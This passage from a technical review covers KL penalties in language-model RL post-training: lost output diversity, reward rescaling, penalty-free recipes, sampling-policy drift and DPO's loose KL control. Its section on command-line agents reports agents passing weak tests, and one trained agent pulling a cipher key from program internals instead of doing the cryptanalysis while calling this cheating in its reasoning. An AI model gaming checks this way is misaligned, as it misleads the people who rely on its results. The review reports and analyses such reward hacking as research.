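Kirk and colleagues also studied LLaMA models that follow general instructions, but in initial tests they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that the diversity scores work poorly on long answers and that RLHF models' longer responses distort the comparison. Their experiments therefore establish a large loss of diversity for short summaries, but not for chat.

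### A stronger penalty did not help

In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues repeated the LLaMA summarization experiment with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher values made the summaries of a post less varied, and GPT-4 generally rated them lower too. In theory, a large β should have restored variety instead, because the optimum approaches the SFT model as β grows.

The optimum can't explain this result, so training must have ended at a policy other than the optimum. With a large β, the noisy log-ratio of each sampled summary may dominate the reward, so that the updates mostly follow that noise, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The experiment covers only one model and one task, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that raising β reliably restores variety.

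### When the optimum is itself narrow

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a policy can also lose variety when training works as intended. The reward, the reference model, the direction of the KL and β completely determine the distribution that training aims at. At common settings, this target often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. A collapsed policy may therefore be the optimal solution to the training objective, in which case more data, computation or exploration would not fix it.

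By "diverse", GX-Chen and colleagues mean that every high-reward response has a high probability. A distribution can fail this test for two reasons.

A small difference in reward can reduce diversity when β, the KL penalty coefficient, is small. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two good answers, and a reward model scores one of them 0.1 points higher. Under the usual preference model, people would choose that answer only 52.5% of the time. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward gives it 1/(1 + e^(−0.1/β)) of the two answers' combined probability.

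| β | Share of the slightly better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | All but about 1 part in 10⁴³ |

With a KL coefficient of β = 1, the policy chooses between answers in the same proportion as people do. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it almost never gives an answer that nearly half of people prefer. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001 in their example and describe it as a common setting.

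The other reason is that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. If the reference model gives A 38% of the time and B 2%, the optimal policy under the KL penalty still gives A 19 times as often as B.

| | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
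| A (correct) | 38% | 61% | 95% |
| B (correct) | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 36% | Under 0.01% |

A remains 19 times as probable as B at every β. Even at β = 0.1, there is a 60% chance that B does not appear in ten sampled answers.

A small reward gap can make the optimum lose variety that the reference model had. When rewards are equal, the optimum only removes wrong answers, so B becomes more common. If a trained policy's correct answers are less varied than the reference model's, equal rewards cannot explain the loss, and the cause must lie in training.

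When a rarer answer has the higher reward, it is as likely as the more common answer at exactly one β, which equals the gap in reward divided by the gap in log-probability under the reference model. In a toy example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and in their simulation the more likely answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. When there are many good answers, a single β will rarely make them all equally likely.

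Switching to a forward-KL penalty doesn't avoid the problem either. It changes the target of training, but equally rewarded answers still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Textbooks often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", which is accurate when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while the forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks will recover them when either KL is fully minimized.

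### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target gives all good responses the same probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reward. In each batch, it selects as an anchor $z$ the good response with the highest reference probability. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big].$$

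Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example with A and B, A is the anchor and keeps a reward of 1. B receives a bonus of β ln 19, which is 0.29 at β = 0.1. This bonus multiplies B's probability relative to A by 19, so the two answers are equally likely at the optimum.

In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded for any valid answer in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

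This experiment shows that MARA can work, but it is weaker evidence that the objective caused the original collapse. Both numbers earn the same reward, so if 1 is more likely than 2 under the original model, it is also more likely at the ordinary optimum. Any run that settled on 2 therefore did not reach that optimum, which suggests that the training process also contributed to the collapse.

A more realistic test trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with a learned reward and evaluated it on creative questions. It added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The "kinds of answer" column counts functionally different responses, and the held-out reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

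| | Held-out reward | Distinct n-grams | Semantic diversity | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the held-out reward and the variety of wording, but it did not recover the semantic diversity that training removed. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a noticeable gain there. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, with about the same structural variety.

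MARA also has a drawback that these tests don't measure. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a reverse KL, it is equivalent to replacing a good response's reference probability with the anchor's when computing the penalty, so above the threshold the penalty no longer favors fluent text over strange text. That seems safe when a checker verifies the answer and its format, but riskier when a learned reward model may overrate gibberish. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of responses rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand possible wordings would receive a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

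An entropy bonus is a simpler alternative. Adding $\eta H(\pi)$ to the penalized objective changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}.$$

If η equals β, the exponent on the reference probability is one half, so A becomes about 4.4 (√19) times as probable as B instead of 19 times. But the bonus also flattens the reference distribution over wrong and incoherent responses, and it weakens the effect of the reward.

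*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. If two outcomes both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scaled rewards are about 1.1 and 10, which encourages the rarer one. Without the KL penalty, this method is designed to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. The penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and serves only to keep the policy near the reference model.

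### A theoretical case for the penalty

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reach a more favorable conclusion about the penalty. They represent planning as finding a path through a graph and study a one-layer transformer that earns a reward for each valid path. Without a penalty, the variety of the model's paths declines throughout training, even after accuracy on the training problems reaches 100%. If the starting model is reasonably capable, adding the penalty preserves variety and helps on new problems, but it sometimes lowers accuracy.

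They prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, the training loss is the same as in SFT on the policy's own correct samples, which helps explain the decline. If one correct path happens to appear more often in a batch, training makes it more likely to appear in the next. All correct paths score the same, so only the penalty opposes this drift.

This result is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument because the two papers apply different standards. In the example with A and B, the penalty keeps B at one in 20 correct answers, which is a success if the goal is to preserve the starting model's variety but a failure if the goal is to make every good answer likely. Preserving the odds of correct solutions is enough if the starting model already finds several of them with reasonable probability. The penalty also reduces accuracy in the example, where 36% of answers are still wrong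 at β = 1.

The proofs assume that each step depends only on the current point and the destination, but real language is far more complex. They show one way the penalty can preserve variety, though it may fail to do so in practice, as Kirk and colleagues' sweep shows.

### Forward KL and other divergences

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, argue that the reverse KL penalty confines a policy to solutions the base model already produces. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of competition problems that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

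| | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward-KL version | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The forward-KL version solved about four more problems than the reverse-KL version in its best case and nearly two fewer in its worst. The published method also includes an entropy bonus and periodically updates the reference model, so the direction of the KL may not be the only cause of these differences. A version that also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low beat the reverse-KL version in three of the four comparisons.

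Deng and colleagues argue that a forward KL, unlike the reverse KL, allows responses that have zero probability under the reference model. But a language model normally gives every token some probability, so the reverse KL strictly rules out few responses. They also measure variety only indirectly, since a model can solve more problems with many attempts while still giving similar answers to each problem.

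*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) uses f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the KL. The method compares the policy with the initial model on samples drawn from the initial model, so no reference model has to run during training. Li et al. report better results on mathematics and database queries, both with one attempt and with several, and less forgetting on other tasks. These results and MARA's give some reason to try other divergences, although direct evidence that they make answers more varied is still limited.

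### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The experiments so far mostly compare a policy with the model that reinforcement learning started from. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined earlier training stages. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. They sampled 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks and removed any reasoning text before measuring diversity.

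The Think models first trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think checkpoint and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. Both series then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity among responses to the same prompt, in percentage points of the base model's level.

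| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

All of the Think models' net loss of variety occurred before reinforcement learning, which then restored a little. In the Instruct models, 61 of the 66 points lost (92%) were lost before reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from a checkpoint that had already lost 62 points, and their SFT stage recovered some variety, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the broader range of sources in the data.

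Reinforcement learning had some large effects that do not show in the averages. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, that stage alone reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RL-Zero's variants may have kept their high diversity partly because training changed them less. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

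In the Think model's stories, diversity of wording and diversity of meaning again moved in opposite directions. The score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity again among correct responses only. On IFEval's instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was lost variety among correct responses. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on HumanEval's programming problems, less than 10% did.

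The narrowing reduces the benefit of drawing several answers and taking the most common one. Two models each solved about 49% of algebra problems with a single answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were more varied, but only 7 for a Think model that had to answer without reasoning.

None of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used a KL penalty, so the study can't show whether a penalty would have preserved or reduced variety. Karouzos and colleagues write that removing the penalty appears to be one of the changes needed to keep more variety, but they had no run with a penalty for comparison.

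These results differ from Kirk and colleagues' finding that PPO severely reduced diversity, and the type of reward is one plausible reason. When β is small, slight differences between learned scores can lead the policy to give one answer almost every time, whereas a checker scores all correct answers equally. The two studies also used different models, tasks and sampling temperatures.

The usual KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model at the start of reinforcement learning, so it can preserve only the diversity that model still has. In Olmo 3, this reference would be a model with only 34% of the base model's semantic diversity in the Think series and 39% in the Instruct series. Measuring the KL from the base model would favor more variety, but it would also penalize the useful changes that SFT and DPO had made.

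## Training without the penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), including Olmo 3, set β to zero. Their developers removed the penalty mostly because of arguments, with few direct tests. The same recipes add new limits on how far the policy may drift from the copy of itself that generates its training samples.

### The arguments for removal

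Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced DAPO, argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning can end up far from its starting point, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues that the penalty is unnecessary when a rule checks the final answer. A learned reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, but such a rule is not learned from data and does not have this limitation. The paper adds that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation.

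Neither DAPO nor Dr. GRPO tested the removal of the penalty on its own. DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time to explain the gain, but removing the penalty was not one of the steps. The Dr. GRPO experiments all used β = 0, so none included the penalty for comparison. Both papers therefore show that training can work without the penalty, but not that removing it helps. Ackermann and colleagues did test the removal on its own, using a rule-based reward. It raised their smallest model's score by about 8 points and a larger model's by almost nothing.

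A policy can improve greatly at a task without moving far from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem one time in a million, a policy that always solves it needs a KL of only 13.8 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.28 points, well below the one-point reward for a correct answer. But training moves the policy much further than this minimum. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, a 10,000-token response accumulates 500 nats and a penalty of 10 points. The penalty also grows with every extra token, so it discourages longer reasoning even when the extra steps help.

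Training without the penalty removes the need to keep a frozen reference copy of the model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the copy takes 8 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model, a fifth of a 40 GB graphics card. For GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, it would take about 1.5 TB, which requires 19 cards with 80 GB each. With the penalty, the reference model must also process every sampled response.

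### How reliable the checkers are

The strongest argument for removing the penalty is that a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. This is convincing for mathematics problems with one correct answer, but less so for agents, whose checkers have to evaluate the state of a whole computer.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work through a command line. They generated about 14,600 tasks, each with an automatic test, and later had another language model audit them. It judged 76% of the tests too weak, so an agent could pass without fully completing the task. In another 11% of tasks, the answer or the tests were in files the agent could read. These figures depend on the auditing model's judgment, but training on the repaired tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter agent's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 59.8% to 65.6%.

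Even the agent trained on repaired tasks sometimes cheated. In one Terminal-Bench task, it was supposed to recover a cipher's key by cryptanalysis, but it imported the key from the program's internals. It called this cheating in its reasoning before it submitted the result. The attempt received no credit.

Rewards that combine a checker with other measures can fail too. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and test scores diverge like this, Verma recommends first examining the reward's components and the agent's behavior, then making the reward depend on correctness. Both this remedy and the repaired tests correct the reward itself, whereas a reference penalty would have limited how far the policy moved toward the faulty reward.

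### Recipes from 2026

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe removing the KL term from an existing method "to accelerate RL improvement", but they don't report a comparison of training with and without it. They trained on a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and tool use, and report stable gains in all four areas.

According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The Olmo 3 developers argued that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates, and reported that doing so caused neither overoptimization nor instability. Olmo 3, GLM-5 and DAPO also changed several other parts of GRPO, so their final scores can't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

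Ivison and colleagues tried a small KL penalty. Lambert, a coauthor, reports that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. This observation comes from a realistic setting, but it is qualitative, with no published coefficient or scores. The lower training reward also doesn't establish that the penalized model was worse on new tasks, because it could partly reflect less exploitation of weak tests.

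The final recipe also improved the 9-billion-parameter agent on tasks outside its training. Its accuracy on AIME problems, with access to a terminal, rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, also rose. So training without the penalty did not damage these related abilities, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training by itself keeps a model fairly close to where it started. These tests all measure problem solving, though, so they provide little evidence about abilities such as translation or open-ended writing.

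### Drift from the sampling policy

Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. Lambert attributes the main danger to drift between the policy being trained and the policy that generates the samples. Training is asynchronous and continues while the agent works, so the policy may be updated several times before a long task ends. The program that generates text and the one that trains the model also round numbers differently, which adds to the mismatch.

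Small differences between the two programs' log-probabilities add up over a long task. If they are random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the total log-ratio over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.1, a factor of about 1.1 in probability. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 1, a factor of about 2.7. In the command-line experiments, instability did not occur in tasks with fewer than 5 turns and increased beyond 10.

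GLM-5 provides a clearer case. Its attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. When the selection method was nondeterministic, performance fell drastically and entropy dropped sharply after a few training steps. Switching to a deterministic method fixed the problem. The policy had probably not moved far from its starting point after so few steps, so distance from the reference model is an unlikely cause.

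A reference penalty does not measure this mismatch, because its formula does not include the sampling program's probabilities. It can still help indirectly by opposing the bad updates the mismatch causes, which may be why Ivison and colleagues saw less severe collapses with it. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty stabilized some runs that trained on old samples.

The newer limits compare each token's probability under the two policies and drop the token from the update if the probabilities differ too much. GLM-5 drops a token when the ratio between its probabilities in the training and sampling programs falls outside the range from 1/2 to 2. (The paper calls the upper limit β, but it is not a penalty coefficient.) Ivison and colleagues use Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, with a threshold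 of 0.1, so it can drop different tokens than GLM-5's rule would.

| Sampling probability | Training probability | Ratio | GLM-5's rule | Difference | DPPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5 | Drop | 0.0004 | Keep |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Keep | 0.15 | Drop |

The ratio for a rare token can be very large even though the token hardly affects the overall distribution. DPPO responds only when a substantial amount of probability has moved.

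These limits need no extra model, because the sampling program can record its probabilities as it generates text. A reference penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model for as long as the two differ, whereas dropping a token only removes that token's influence on the update. Like PPO's clipping, these limits let small changes add up over a run.

A KL penalty can also limit this kind of drift if it measures distance from a recent policy. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) compares a method that uses such a penalty with GRPO in seven matched settings where the samples came from older policies. The new method had higher average accuracy on held-out problems in all seven, by up to 2.58 percentage points. When the allowed age of the samples increased from 4 to 16, its average accuracy rose while GRPO's fell. The gains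 are modest, but their consistency supports the view that drift from the sampling policy is a problem in itself.

Ivison and colleagues also made training more stable by computing the model's final layer at higher precision, sampling 32 responses per task instead of 8, and making the simulated computers more reliable. With the last change alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. Some of the instability therefore came from faulty infrastructure, which neither kind of limit addresses.

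### The case for keeping a penalty

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, is the best-known recipe for training on verifiable rewards that kept the penalty. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and found that the penalty helped keep training stable and entropy high. It also noted that many recipes without the penalty start from a base model, while its own started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Staying close to the starting model is more useful when that model already reasons well.

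Over a long run, however, the KL term came to dominate the loss, and the policy stopped improving. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. Each reset returns the penalty to zero and lets the policy move further from the starting model. *ProRL*'s method is thus intermediate between penalizing distance from a fixed reference and only limiting the size of each update. The trained model's average accuracy on mathematics was 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model's, but the recipe also used DAPO's wider clipping and prompt filtering, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty or the resets.

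There is also a theoretical reason to prefer a very small β to none. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a model that first chooses a strategy and then produces an answer. Without a KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start of training.

A simple case shows how this happens. Take the earlier example in which the reference model gives correct answer A 38% of the time, correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, and treat the wrong answers as one response. Under exact gradient ascent on expected reward, the logit of each response changes at the rate

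$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A and B have the same reward, so A's logit initially rises 19 times as fast as B's because A is 19 times as probable. Solving the equation gives the following probabilities as accuracy rises.

| | Start | 95% accuracy | 99.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 38% | 93.9% | 99.6% |
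| B (correct) | 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| A relative to B | 19 times | 96 times | 475 times |

B becomes rarer even though it is always correct. With any positive β, the optimum would keep A 19 times as likely as B. But when β is tiny, the pull toward that optimum is weak, and a run of a few hundred steps may end long before the pull has much effect. The theory describes where training eventually leads, so it gives no minimum β for practical use.

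Another option is to penalize only the loss of correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that samples responses from the policy and the reference model, keeps those that a checker verifies, and compares the two models' distributions over them. Its loss brings these distributions closer by raising the probability of the reference model's correct responses and lowering the probability of the policy's own.

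In the example, a policy that gives A 95% of the time and B 5% matches the reference model's proportions among correct answers, so the new penalty is zero, while the ordinary KL is 0.92 nats. If the policy dropped B, the new penalty would push it to restore B. The main objection to the ordinary penalty is that it also penalizes the removal of wrong answers, and the new penalty avoids this. But it requires samples from the reference model, so it loses the savings in memory and computation.

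### What carries over to human preferences

The Dr. GRPO argument for removing the penalty depends on a rule-based checker, so it implies that the penalty is still useful with a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues' results support this, since removing the penalty made accuracy collapse when a language model judged the answers but not when a rule did.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different learned reward. A small teacher model is first trained with reinforcement learning. A stronger student then receives a reward for each token equal to the log-ratio of the teacher's probability for that token after training to its probability before. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student may write text to which both versions of the teacher assign very low probability, where the log-ratio can be large but meaningless.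 If the penalty is too strong, the student can't learn the teacher's improvement. The best coefficient differed between pairs of models, and a larger reward did not reliably mean better validation results.

Some current recipes nevertheless train on learned rewards without a reference penalty. Olmo 3 was first trained on preference pairs with DPO, whose loss contains a reference model. Its later reinforcement learning had no penalty and included general chat prompts, with another language model grading the responses. GLM-5 has a separate stage for qualities such as factual accuracy, empathy and good writing. Its developers combine fixed rules, reward models that output scores, and language models that write evaluations, because each has different weaknesses. They consider the score-based reward models more vulnerable to reward hacking, and the written evaluations more robust but noisier.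 They also use human experts' responses as style examples, since training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

GLM-5's final stage then uses a KL objective to repair earlier losses. Training on one goal after another had gradually weakened skills from previous stages, so the developers used the final checkpoints of those stages as teachers. The policy responds to prompts from a teacher's own training set, and each token's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

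$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This is the negative of the k1 estimator, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Closeness to the earlier model is the only goal, with no task reward. The objective measures the distance on prompts for the skills that GLM-5 needs to recover, whereas the usual penalty covers only the new task's prompts.

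These recipes show that developers can train on learned rewards without a reference penalty if they have other safeguards. Neither GLM-5 nor Olmo 3 compares those safeguards with a penalty on preference rewards, so the recipes don't show that the safeguards work better. For a developer with a single reward model and no such safeguards, the experiments on reward hacking are more relevant than the success of penalty-free training on mathematics.

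## How far direct preference optimization moves from its reference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 used before its penalty-free reinforcement learning, also uses a reference model. The DPO loss comes from the same penalized objective as RLHF and has the same coefficient β. But DPO training never samples from the policy or computes a KL divergence, so β limits how far the policy moves much less tightly than in RLHF.

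### Where β enters the loss

The derivation starts from the tilted reference, the optimum of the penalized objective. Solving its formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference, and only the two models' probabilities remain. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula, which means minimizing

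$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ is zero when training starts from the reference model, so the loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. Multiplying the gap in nats by β gives the predicted log-odds that people prefer $y^+$. If people prefer $y^+$ 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, and the average loss over many such comparisons is lowest when the gap is about 1/β. This is about 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

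The reference model has an even smaller role. Rearranging the gap gives

$$\Delta=\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair and could be computed before training. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, this number is zero, and the loss for that pair is the same as it would be without a reference model.

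### Why β does not limit the KL

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses a probability of 0.1 each. The table shows three policies that training could reach.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Preferred response gains | 0.20 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
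| Both fall, all others gain in proportion | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Both fall, one rare response gains | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 13.0 |

In the last row, a response with a reference probability of one in a million receives all the remaining probability. All three policies have the same gap, 6.2 nats, and therefore the same loss. The penalized objective in RLHF would deduct about 1.3 more points of reward from the last policy than from the one above it. DPO does not distinguish between them because its loss has no term for responses outside the data.

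Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an even simpler case. If one person prefers the first of two responses and another prefers the second, the loss is lowest when the two log-ratios are equal. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the policy could reach this minimum by giving each half of its probability, or by giving both almost none and putting the rest on a third response that nobody compared. They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy set of sequences with a single preference, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Much of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, and the amounts varied considerably between repeated DPO runs.

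Still, β has some influence on the distance. As the gap Δ widens, each pair's gradient weight shrinks in proportion to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At a gap of 50 nats, the weight is about 1% of its initial value if β is 0.1, but 76% if β is 0.01. With a smaller β, each pair therefore keeps moving the policy for longer, and the final KL tends to be higher. The final KL also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how the network generalizes.

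### Preferences that always agree

Even the gap has a finite best value only when people sometimes disagree about which response is better. If they prefer $y^+$ with probability $p$, that value is the log-odds of $p$ divided by β.

| Share preferring $y^+$ | Best gap at β = 0.1 | Best gap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 nats | 1 nat |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 99.99% | 92 nats | 9.2 nats |
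| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

In the last row, β no longer affects the optimum. Most preference datasets record a single judgment for each pair, so the recorded share is 100% even if people would disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's logistic loss, which always decreases as the gap grows, and conclude that DPO does not effectively enforce its KL constraint (*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). Training a reward model on the same labels also pushes it to exaggerate differences, but RLHF can clip or normalize its scores and then penalizes the KL on the policy's own samples.

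Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic one. Rafailov and colleagues write it as $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$. This loss is lowest when the gap Δ is 1/β, however consistent the labels are. At β = 0.1, widening the gap from 10 to 50 nats lowers the DPO loss from 0.31 to 0.007 but raises the IPO loss from 0 to 16. The quadratic loss therefore keeps the gap from growing without limit. IPO does not address the other problem, because the three trained policies in the earlier example also have the same IPO loss.

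### Win rate rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether direct methods overoptimize as RLHF does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops falling once the gap between the preferred and rejected summaries reaches a fixed size. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

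With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a large KL budget did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The smallest model reached a much higher KL than the others at the same settings and overoptimized almost immediately. IPO generally reached a lower KL than DPO at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. This partly supports the argument about the logistic loss, although the same β may not constrain both methods equally.

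Gao and colleagues fitted their reinforcement learning results with the formula $d\,(a-b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL. The same formula also fit these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in $d$, which they used for best-of-n, fit about as well, so the data are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL grows than that they follow this particular formula.

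Part of the decline could come from length, since DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs. It changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too. The corrected model also did worse than the standard one at low KL.

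A developer can't detect the decline from the training statistics, because within a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. This is consistent with the theoretical point in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. The main experiments cover one task and models from 2023, though a smaller test with Gemma 2 on dialogue showed the same pattern.

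### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, as in the last two rows of the worked example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on test data, so it is not limited to the training pairs.

Some decline is expected. The reference model has often trained on the preferred responses, so they resemble its own samples. Averaged over those samples, the log-ratio is

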